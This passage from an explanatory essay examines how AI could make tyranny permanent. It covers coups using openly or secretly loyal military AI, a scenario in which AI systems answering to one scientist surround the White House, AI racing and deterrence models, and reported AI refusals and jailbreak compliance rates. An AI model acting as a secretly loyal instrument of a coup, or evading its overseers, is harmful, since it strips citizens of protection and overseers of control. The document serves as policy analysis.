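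Copies that had spent decades doing different work might also disagree about what the founder wanted, just as religious movements and political parties have split over texts all their members held sacred. An AI institution could settle such disputes by a vote among its copies or by asking the original. Either method would always produce an answer, but the original might be guessing about things that did not exist in the founder's lifetime.

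Disputes over interpretation make it less likely that a founder's exact wishes would survive for a million years, but machines that guessed at his ideology and got it wrong might still keep a tyranny going. Human successors often had their own reasons to soften a regime, such as a wish to live without fear of the next purge. An AI that drifted away from its original goals would not necessarily become more merciful.

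It is also unclear how many rulers would want an AI heir. An AI that defends the regime's goals against everybody must also resist the ruler when he changes his mind, and few dictators would willingly build something that could overrule them. Some rulers have wanted to live longer. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who took supposed elixirs of immortality, and Kim Il-sung, who received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. But wanting to live longer doesn't show that a ruler would want to be bound by his past decisions.

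The ruler could keep the power to override the AI during his lifetime and have that power expire when he died. The AI would then need a reliable way to tell that he was dead. Plotters might fake his death to end his control, or hide his real death to keep giving orders in his name. If he left the override to a human heir, the regime would again depend on what that person wanted.

A regime could become permanent without anyone intending it to, though. A ruler who cared only about his own safety might order his AI to prevent anyone from changing the system, then die before thinking about what should happen next. The AI might keep following the order unless he had told it to stop.

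## How might such a state arise or dominate others, and how likely is that?

People who worry about AI tyranny usually describe one of three ways it could begin. An existing dictatorship could use AI to make itself permanent, insiders in a democracy could use AI to seize power, or one state could get so far ahead in AI that it subdues the rest. One of these could lead to another. Davidson and colleagues point out that whoever staged a coup in the country with the best AI, currently the United States, might go on to control the rest of the world. Some add a fourth, in which totalitarians take over a world government.

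### A dictatorship that entrenches itself

In the simplest scenario, which 80,000 Hours calls "one country is lost", a totalitarian government in a large country uses AI to entrench itself without conquering other countries. It could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. It wouldn't need a coup, because it already controls the police and the courts.

Amodei thinks this may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology. He also argues that a balance of power between states would not prevent it. As in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, several rival powers could each have powerful AI and use it on their own populations, who would have none.

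However, other people in a dictatorship also want power. On Svolik's account, senior officials can restrain a dictator only while they can still threaten to overthrow him. A general who learns that his leader is acquiring an army of machines that only the leader will control has a good reason to try to overthrow him before it arrives. Davidson and colleagues say that someone could use advanced AI to seize power in an autocracy as well as in a democracy. An attempt to entrench a regime might therefore start a fight over who controls it, and the winner might not be any kinder than the loser.

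### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks possible tyrants by their access to AI, the political power they already have and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it scores highly on all three. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it, and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that he bears no ill will towards China and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most under such a tyranny.

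Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons and intelligence tools because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But he warns that these tools need so few operators that a government might get around the laws and customs that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens.

Next are other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, many of them built by foreign companies. A government could seize these and run the AI inside, but this would not enable it to develop better AI. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build a tyranny is illegal.

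Amodei has a commercial interest in this ranking, since Anthropic competes with Chinese companies. Davidson and colleagues instead think the biggest risks come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk.

### How insiders could take over a democracy

Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a leader could overcome this obstacle. He could have machines that are openly loyal to him, machines that are secretly loyal to him, or far better AI than anyone else.

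Open loyalty might develop without anyone planning a coup. Suppose tension with a rival is rising and an army rushes to replace some of its soldiers with robots. The president is commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable to design the robots to follow his orders. Their developers train them to obey both the president and the law, but never settle which takes priority if the two conflict. Later the president gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. The whole army would not need to be automated for this to work, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

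Preventing this by making the robots refuse illegal orders is harder than it sounds. In a constitutional crisis, the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal, and the robots would have to take a side. Commanders may not trust a machine to make that judgement. The president could also use AI to write a legal justification that the robots would accept.

Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to become more concentrated. Training it is getting more expensive, so fewer companies will be able to afford it, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security. Within a project, many employees can use the newest models today because they need them for their research, but once AI does the research, only a few executives or officials may have unrestricted access. Outsiders might not know how capable the AI is. When Davidson and colleagues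 published their work in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

A small group with such an advantage could hack an army's machines, or secretly design and build military machines of its own. Building its own would work even if the country's army had not automated anything. The group could also use its AI to take over by more traditional means, such as looking for weak points in the constitution and then gradually disabling the courts and elections.

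Davidson and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to illustrate how these elements could combine. The US government puts all its advanced AI development under one scientist. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and uses these systems to make the army's robots secretly loyal to him as well. When the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict, the scientist orders the robots to surround the White House.

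The steps in the story are consistent with one another, but the story doesn't show that they are likely. It depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and on an army that has put such AI in charge of robots that can replace soldiers. Military procurement is slow, and officers have strong reasons to look for this kind of flaw. Several companies with similar AI could check one another's work. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate a probability, but they think countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, a government could ensure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

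### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on military AI. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Department asked in January 2026 for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

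According to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, determined on 3 March that buying AI from Anthropic created a supply-chain risk to national security, and the Department cancelled its contracts with the company. The supply-chain-risk label also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the government has traditionally applied the label to foreign adversaries.

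The government holds that the president and his commanders, rather than a company, should decide how the military operates. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government has also said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

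Anthropic says it accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Amodei has argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also claims that the government punished it for stating its position publicly.

The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in a case about wider restrictions on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority therefore thought the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge replied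 that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

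This case is directly relevant to the coup scenario. Davidson and colleagues hope that limits built into AI systems can block some of the orders a soldier might refuse on grounds of conscience, and they list technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove on his own. But a government can drop a supplier that insists on such terms and look for another, so one company's refusal protects citizens only if its competitors also refuse or the law imposes the same limits on everyone.

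The government's objection also has some force. If a company could decide when an army's machines will work, its executives would have the kind of unchecked power that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Limits set by law would avoid this problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and suggests that judges or a legal panel could have an "off switch" for such weapons. The dispute is not evidence that the government was planning to seize power, but it does show that people can argue in good faith over the first steps of the coup scenario long before anyone intends a coup.

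### How a lead of months could grow

To subdue the others, a state would need a decisive strategic advantage, and current leads in AI look much too small to provide one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The difference in compute is probably larger. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Those clusters made up only 10–20% of the world total, and a government could have unreported ones. Few people doubt that the United States is ahead. Amodei, who campaigns for restrictions on selling chips to China, says that China is several years behind in its ability to mass-produce the most advanced chips.

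The argument that such a lead could become decisive depends on AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose two countries are seven months apart and progressing at the same rate, and the leader then builds an AI system that makes its research ten times as fast. The follower needs seven more months to build the same system. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old rate, which puts it almost six years ahead. Once the follower has the system too, it is still seven months behind, but each of those months now represents ten months of progress at the old rate.

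This example assumes that research stays ten times as fast, which it might not. Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest discoveries come first. Suppose the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes a year. Ten doublings would take about three years if each took 30% less time than the one before, but 26 years if each took 20% more. In the slower case, the follower would have plenty of time to catch up.

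Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Much of the disagreement is about compute, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting to use them. Davidson and colleagues point out that the leader could try to prolong its advantage by buying more chips or sabotaging its rivals.

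Even a six-year lead in software research is not the same as a six-year lead in military power. Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI might be like "an army of medieval swordsmen" facing Marines from the Second World War, but he offers no calculation to support this. The Marines would also have needed manufactured supplies such as ships, fuel and ammunition.

### Factories and spies

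Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This was probably the closest any country has come to a decisive strategic advantage in modern history, but America did not subdue the Soviet Union. In 1947, the United States had only about a dozen bombs, most of its soldiers had gone home, and few Americans wanted another war. Spies had given the Soviet government the design of the plutonium bomb, and it tested a close copy in August 1949, earlier than most American experts had expected.

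The same obstacles could slow a state with superior AI. Its AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but the state would still need factories, metals and batteries to build millions of them. China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States makes roughly a sixth. If the United States led in AI, it would still have to overcome China's lead in production.

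AI might eventually remove this obstacle too. If robots could build factories and more robots, so that output doubled every year, the leader would produce about a thousand times its starting output after ten years, but only twice as much after one. So a lead that disappears within a year or two may be too short to matter, however impressive the AI is.

Some attacks would not require factories. Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and a government that had lost control of its power grid might give in to threats. 80,000 Hours also mentions the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States overwhelmed Iraq with precision weapons and computers. But Iraq was already far weaker than the United States. After the United States invaded again in 2003, it could not control the country despite the same technical superiority. Machine police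 might have made the occupation easier, but they would not have won Iraqis' support for it.

AI is also much easier to steal than a bomber fleet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

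These methods would work less well in a fast race. A leader could stop rivals from learning from its best models' answers by keeping those models to itself, and a thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model. The stolen copy would also go out of date quickly. If research were ten times as fast as today, a month-old copy would be as far behind as a ten-month-old copy is now. Theft could help rivals catch up with a leading autocracy, but it could also let an autocracy catch up with a democracy that would otherwise have stayed ahead.

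### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

A country with nuclear weapons might be impossible to conquer, even for a state with far better AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make this case in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). To defeat deterrence, they argue, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched in return. AI could help with each of these, but they doubt it could help enough to make a leader confident of escaping retaliation.

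To disarm a country, an attacker would need a near-perfect chance of destroying each of its missiles. Suppose that the country has 200 missiles in separate places, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and on average two would survive. If the chance of destroying each missile rose to 99.9%, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one survived, and few leaders would accept that risk in return for world domination.

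This calculation assumes that the missiles fail independently. A cyberattack on the command system might stop all of them at once, so it may threaten deterrence more than better targeting does. But the attacker could hardly test it beforehand, and would have to rely on its AI's prediction that the attack would work on the first attempt.

Scholars already disagreed about how safe nuclear forces are from modern technology. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that precise weapons and better sensors were making missiles much easier to find and destroy. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), thinks AI may help the side hiding its weapons at least as much as the side searching for them, because it can produce decoys and false signals. A country that feels threatened can also build more missiles, which is technically easier than finding every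 submarine in an ocean.

Amodei is less confident than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that nuclear deterrence would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Losing those satellites would deprive a country of warning, but any surviving submarines could still retaliate. He admits that such attacks may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

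He also argues that even if every missile worked, a government might not be willing to start a nuclear war over an invasion by drones, and its enemy might guess this. If the enemy gained control gradually through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a moment when a nuclear response seemed justified. This seems to be an old problem with deterrence, which has never been good at preventing small encroachments, but AI could make the encroachments much larger.

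Deterrence would also leave most of the world unprotected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some others rely on an ally's promise to use them, and the rest have no nuclear protection. A state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate many of those countries without challenging a nuclear power's deterrent. The most likely result of a big lead may therefore be a very powerful state that other nuclear powers can still resist, rather than a world government imposed by force. Their ability to resist would do little to help people living inside an autocracy.

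### How likely is it?

The few published estimates of the chance of permanent totalitarianism all rest mostly on judgement. Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' article on the subject, calculates his by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. An early version gave about 1 in 30,000, and a later version gives about 1 in 330 over roughly the next century.

| | Early version | Later version |
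|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI gives whoever controls it a decisive edge: 10% | Entrenchment becomes technically possible: 25% |
| Ruler | A totalitarian state gets this AI first, or the first state to get it becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench its rule: 25% |
| Success | The state entrenches its rule forever: 1% | The attempt gains a decisive advantage and succeeds: 5% |
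| Result | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so we can multiply them, but this also compounds any errors. The later result is about 100 times the early one, although no single probability increased by more than a factor of about eight. If you keep the later figures but think an attempt would succeed 20% of the time, the result rises to 1.25%, or 1 in 80. If you instead change only the chance that entrenchment becomes possible, to 90%, the result is 1.1%.

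Clare does not claim much precision for these estimates. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), he says only that he thinks the chance is "much less than 1%". His estimate for the last step is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so other countries shouldn't treat the low total as a reason to stop resisting.

A more basic problem is that the calculation requires an advantage over rivals, so it leaves out the "one country is lost" scenario, which 80,000 Hours itself thinks may be the most likely.

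David Althaus, who has written about the long-term danger from malevolent leaders, objected to the figure of 1 in 30,000 on similar grounds. He agrees that one totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. But he thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of it and causes enormous suffering there indefinitely. He also doubts that other countries would unite against such a regime, since autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan did.

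The expected loss is much larger if we also count regimes that control only part of humanity's future. A 1% chance that such a regime permanently controls a fifth of the future would mean an expected loss of 0.2%, about 60 times the loss from a 1 in 30,000 chance of losing everything. Althaus suggests a fifth or a quarter as a naive guess because autocracies now produce about that share of the world's output. That guess assumes these regimes never reform, which the twentieth century gives reason to doubt unless AI removes the usual causes of change. Most of these autocracies are also not totalitarian.

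In a 2008 chapter, Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's later figure. The agreement doesn't mean much, because the two were answering different questions. Caplan requires a world government, and he made his estimate long before modern AI. Clare also knew about Caplan's estimate when he made his own.

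Caplan's estimate depends heavily on how many independent countries there are. It falls to 0.1% if their number does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one is left. His overall figure of 5% therefore implies at most a one in five chance of the world ending up with a single country. Someone who thought AI made global conquest much more likely would have to raise the 5%, even if they agreed with Caplan about everything else. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

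AI researchers seem more worried, but they were answering a broader question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their population. The question did not cover how likely the scenario was or whether such control would last, so a researcher thinking only of surveillance in Xinjiang could have given the same answer as one who feared a permanent dictatorship.

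## Does the danger argue for coordination or for getting ahead?

People who fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent disagree about what governments should do. Some want democracies to build the most powerful AI first, so that no dictatorship gets the chance. Others want rival states to hold back together, because a race would make disaster more likely and give the winner power that nobody could check. Under another proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to dominate them.

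### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and feared that it could also make totalitarian rule last, so he wanted the United States to compete fiercely. He thought a comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because the leader could give up part of it to spend more time on safety when AI began to improve itself quickly. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

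Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument by imagining two versions of 2028. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, so democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and army. Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use advanced AI to cement its rule.

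Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on chips. Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too little compute, and they keep up partly by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign datacentres and training their models on the outputs of American models. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic wants the government to block all three practices and to promote American AI abroad. These measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

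Anthropic also argues that an American lead over China would make AI safer. If the two countries were nearly level, companies in both would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate them. Anthropic considers Chinese safety practices weaker than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

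The paper claims that a large American lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China. The reasoning is that a government far behind has more to gain from an agreement and less hope of winning without one. Anthropic offers little evidence for this, and the history of nuclear weapons is evidence against it. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The first agreements to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The delay had other causes, including the lack of satellites to check compliance, but a country that is behind may well suspect that an agreement is meant to keep it behind.

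Some of the paper's statements about repression also go further than the evidence. The paper claims that Chinese surveillance exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent more effectively, but Beraja and his colleagues found only weak evidence that buying this technology keeps autocrats in power.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. The title refers to a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

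If that is right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. They could start with cyberattacks or a limited strike on datacentres, hoping the United States would not risk nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race themselves. But if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race to win. The project would probably not stay secret, because it would need enormous datacentres. And if its rivals had a real chance of winning, the race would be too close for the United States to have extra time for safety.

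Better security would not solve the problem. The project's rivals can easily keep up if spies can steal its results, and they have more reason to use force if spies cannot.

A race would also make loss of control more likely. A superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every other country's army and AI, because otherwise the other countries would catch up or intervene. Engineers would then have very little time to check whether their safety methods still worked on each new system. And a government that feared losing would be tempted to move researchers from safety work to making the AI more capable.

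A democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship could still become a dictatorship, even if it won and kept control of its AI. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it for the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe, and the race would give officials a good excuse for haste and secrecy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner never made clear how an American lead would produce a safe world. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without intolerable harm. It would also have to care about safety once it was ahead. They doubt that the Trump administration would, as it has talked of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern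 about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

These arguments are stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Anthropic. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, and a country can want better AI than its rivals without trying to make their nuclear weapons useless. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction, and say that keeping a general technological advantage doesn't require a race to superintelligence. However, Anthropic hopes for a lead that keeps growing because better AI helps to build better AI, and it calls an overwhelming American advantage a "powerful deterrent". Chinese officials would have to guess where that growth was meant to stop, so they might find it hard to tell the two aims apart.

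### A race between two states

Whether states can avoid a race depends partly on what kind of dilemma they are in. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a *trust dilemma*, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma.

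Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values winning at 10, mutual restraint at 8 and a disaster that ruins both countries at 0. Mutual restraint is worth less than winning because the state gives up its chance of supremacy and gets the benefits of AI later. Living under a victorious rival is worth *L*, and people disagree a great deal about its value. The chance of disaster is 30% if one state races and 50% if both do. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win.

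A state that races alone can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect 0.7 × *L*. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × (10 + *L*)/2, or 2.5 + 0.25*L*. The table gives the results for two values of *L* and for a case in which racing alone carries only a 10% risk of disaster.

| Value of *L* | Risk if one state races | Choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
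|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 30% | Race | 7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 30% | Hold back | 8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 30% | Race | 7 | 4 |
| 0 | 10% | Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 10% | Race | 9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10% | Hold back | 8 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 10% | Race | 9 | 4 |

If *L* is 0, a state thinks that its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With a 30% risk of disaster, it should hold back if its rival does, since 8 is better than 7, but race if its rival races, since 2.5 is better than 0. This is a trust dilemma, and the state should hold back if it is more than about 71% sure that its rival will. A state that thinks life under its rival would be worse than extinction would need more assurance. If *L* were −10, for example, it would have to be more than 87.5% sure.

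If *L* is 6, the state would dislike its rival's victory but could live with it. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, though only just if the rival races (4.2 against 4), so the state doesn't need to trust its rival. This holds once *L* is above about 5.6, so a state doesn't have to be indifferent to losing to prefer restraint.

If the risk of racing alone falls to 10%, a state gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back, because it gets 9 instead of 8. If *L* is 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 2.5 each, although both could have had 8 by holding back. If *L* is 6, each state wants to be the only one racing but would rather hold back than race against a determined rival, so the advantage goes to whichever government first convinces the other that it will never stop.

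Safety research that makes racing less dangerous can also make it more tempting. Suppose better methods cut the risk from 30% to 10% when one state races, and from 50% to 20% when both do. If *L* is 0, both states now race and get 4 each, half of what they had under mutual restraint. A government that learns how to make AI reliably obedient may therefore be more willing to race for power over others.

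Rendall and colleagues nevertheless want states to share safety methods even if they cannot agree on anything else, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods makes most sense if a race is likely anyway, because it then reduces the damage. If mutual restraint is holding, it matters more that sharing could tempt states to abandon it.

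### What verification would have to achieve

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections do not need to be perfect, and the trust dilemma supports this. If racing together carried a 50% risk of disaster, inspectors would only have to make each government more than 71% sure that the other was holding back. The worse a race would be, the less assurance a government needs. At an 80% risk, each would need to be only a little over 50% sure.

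In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance is not enough, because each state wants to cheat even if it trusts its rival not to. Inspections would have to make cheating worse for a state than complying. Suppose a state that is caught early loses its head start because its rival begins to race too. With an *L* of 0, the cheater then gets 2.5 instead of 9, and cheating becomes worse than complying if the chance of being caught is more than about 15%. This threshold is low, but it assumes that inspectors would catch the cheater early enough for the other state to catch up. If AI progress became very fast, catching the cheater after a few months might be too late.

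The threat to race also has to be believable. If *L* is 6 and the risk of racing alone is 10%, a state that discovers cheating gets 5.4 by continuing to hold back and only 4 by racing. The cheater knows this, so it may ignore the threat. An agreement between states that don't greatly fear each other might therefore need another penalty, such as trade sanctions.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when they wrote. The most advanced AI now comes from companies that sell it to millions of customers and need large amounts of compute both to train new models and to run existing ones. Inspectors would have to work out what was happening inside data centers that also had legitimate uses. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would become harder if a developer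 could spread its training over many sites or needed much less compute.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model, in which one state can be ahead and neither knows how hard superintelligence is to build. Each can pause, which removes the danger, or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that there are four possible situations:

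- both states pause because each thinks a catastrophe would be too costly
- both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe
- each prefers to pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust
- the leader pauses while the state behind it races to overtake.

Two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, because a small shortcut on safety could then decide the winner. This supports Anthropic's fear of a close race. But a big lead doesn't solve the problem either, because a leader that feared catastrophe might slow down and give the other state its best chance to overtake. Chip controls could reduce that chance, which is one reason someone might want both a slower pace and tight controls.

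When neither state is sure it could build superintelligence, pausing becomes attractive in more cases. A series of impressive breakthroughs might therefore make an agreement harder by convincing governments that they could build it. But breakthroughs could also make the danger more vivid and push governments towards an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could serve each state's own interests, although they think the conditions for one are still limited. They released their work in May 2026 without peer review. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys that asked about several kinds of bad outcome. If the true risk were 1% or 60%, the states might behave very differently.

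All these models treat a state as a single person, which leaves out the danger of tyranny at home. Suppose victory has a one in five chance of turning a democracy into a dictatorship, an outcome its citizens value at 0. Winning is then worth 8 to them instead of 10, and racing alone with a 30% risk of disaster is worth only 5.6. A president who expected to be in charge either way might still value winning at 10. The people who decide whether to race may therefore have the least to fear from an all-powerful government.

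### How bad would the rival's victory be?

Much of the disagreement over racing is about *L*. Anthropic thinks the world would be much worse if China led in AI than if democracies did. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find and combine software flaws by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

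People who put *L* very low may accept a great deal to prevent it. The historian Hal Brands argued in "The Age of Amorality" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024) that the United States cannot defend a liberal world order with liberal partners alone. It allied with Stalin against Hitler and supported dictators during the Cold War, and Brands thinks competition with today's autocracies will require similar compromises, within limits. He was writing about foreign policy in general, but the same reasoning could justify building large AI datacentres in friendly autocracies. Amodei, however, ranks the governments that host such datacentres third on his list of possible AI tyrants.

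Critics reply that a regime's repression at home doesn't prove that it plans to rule other countries. Nazi Germany wanted to conquer its neighbours, but the rulers of Communist Albania, one of the most repressive states in Europe, mostly wanted to isolate it from the rest of the world. Camps in Xinjiang are strong evidence of how the Chinese government would treat people it controlled, but much weaker evidence of how many people it wants to control. Its behaviour abroad is more relevant. It claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and it harasses critics in other countries, but none of this amounts to a plan to govern America.

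Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that American owners would still control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

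The main weakness of this criticism is that intentions can change. A government with no plan to dominate other countries might form one if it found that they could no longer stop it. That is a reason to fear any state with a decisive advantage, including the United States, so it supports preventing such an advantage more clearly than winning one.

The value of *L* also depends on who is choosing it. Someone in Taiwan has reason to set it far lower for a Chinese victory than someone in Brazil does. For the Chinese government, *L* is the value of life after an American victory. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei once described the goal of democratic military superiority as an "eternal 1991". To the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power. Such language makes losing look worse to the rival and so, in the example, makes it more likely to race.

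### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop an AI race without requiring states to trust each other. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training, and finally attack its power supply or datacentres. The prospect of sabotage would deter any state from making a bid.

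The three also explain why officials might otherwise accept enormous risks. During the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red", meaning that they preferred nuclear war to communist rule. Officials who thought about AI in the same way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of it if the alternative was falling behind. In the example, *L* is below 0 for these officials.

Sabotage could deter racing without working every time. Take the case in which racing alone carries a 10% risk and is worth 9. Suppose successful sabotage leaves each state with 5, because the racer has lost its datacentres and relations are terrible. Racing is then worse than holding back if sabotage succeeds more than a quarter of the time. But the threat is believable only from a state that greatly fears losing. If *L* is 6, a state that does nothing can expect 5.4, so it would not gain from sabotage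 even if success were certain.

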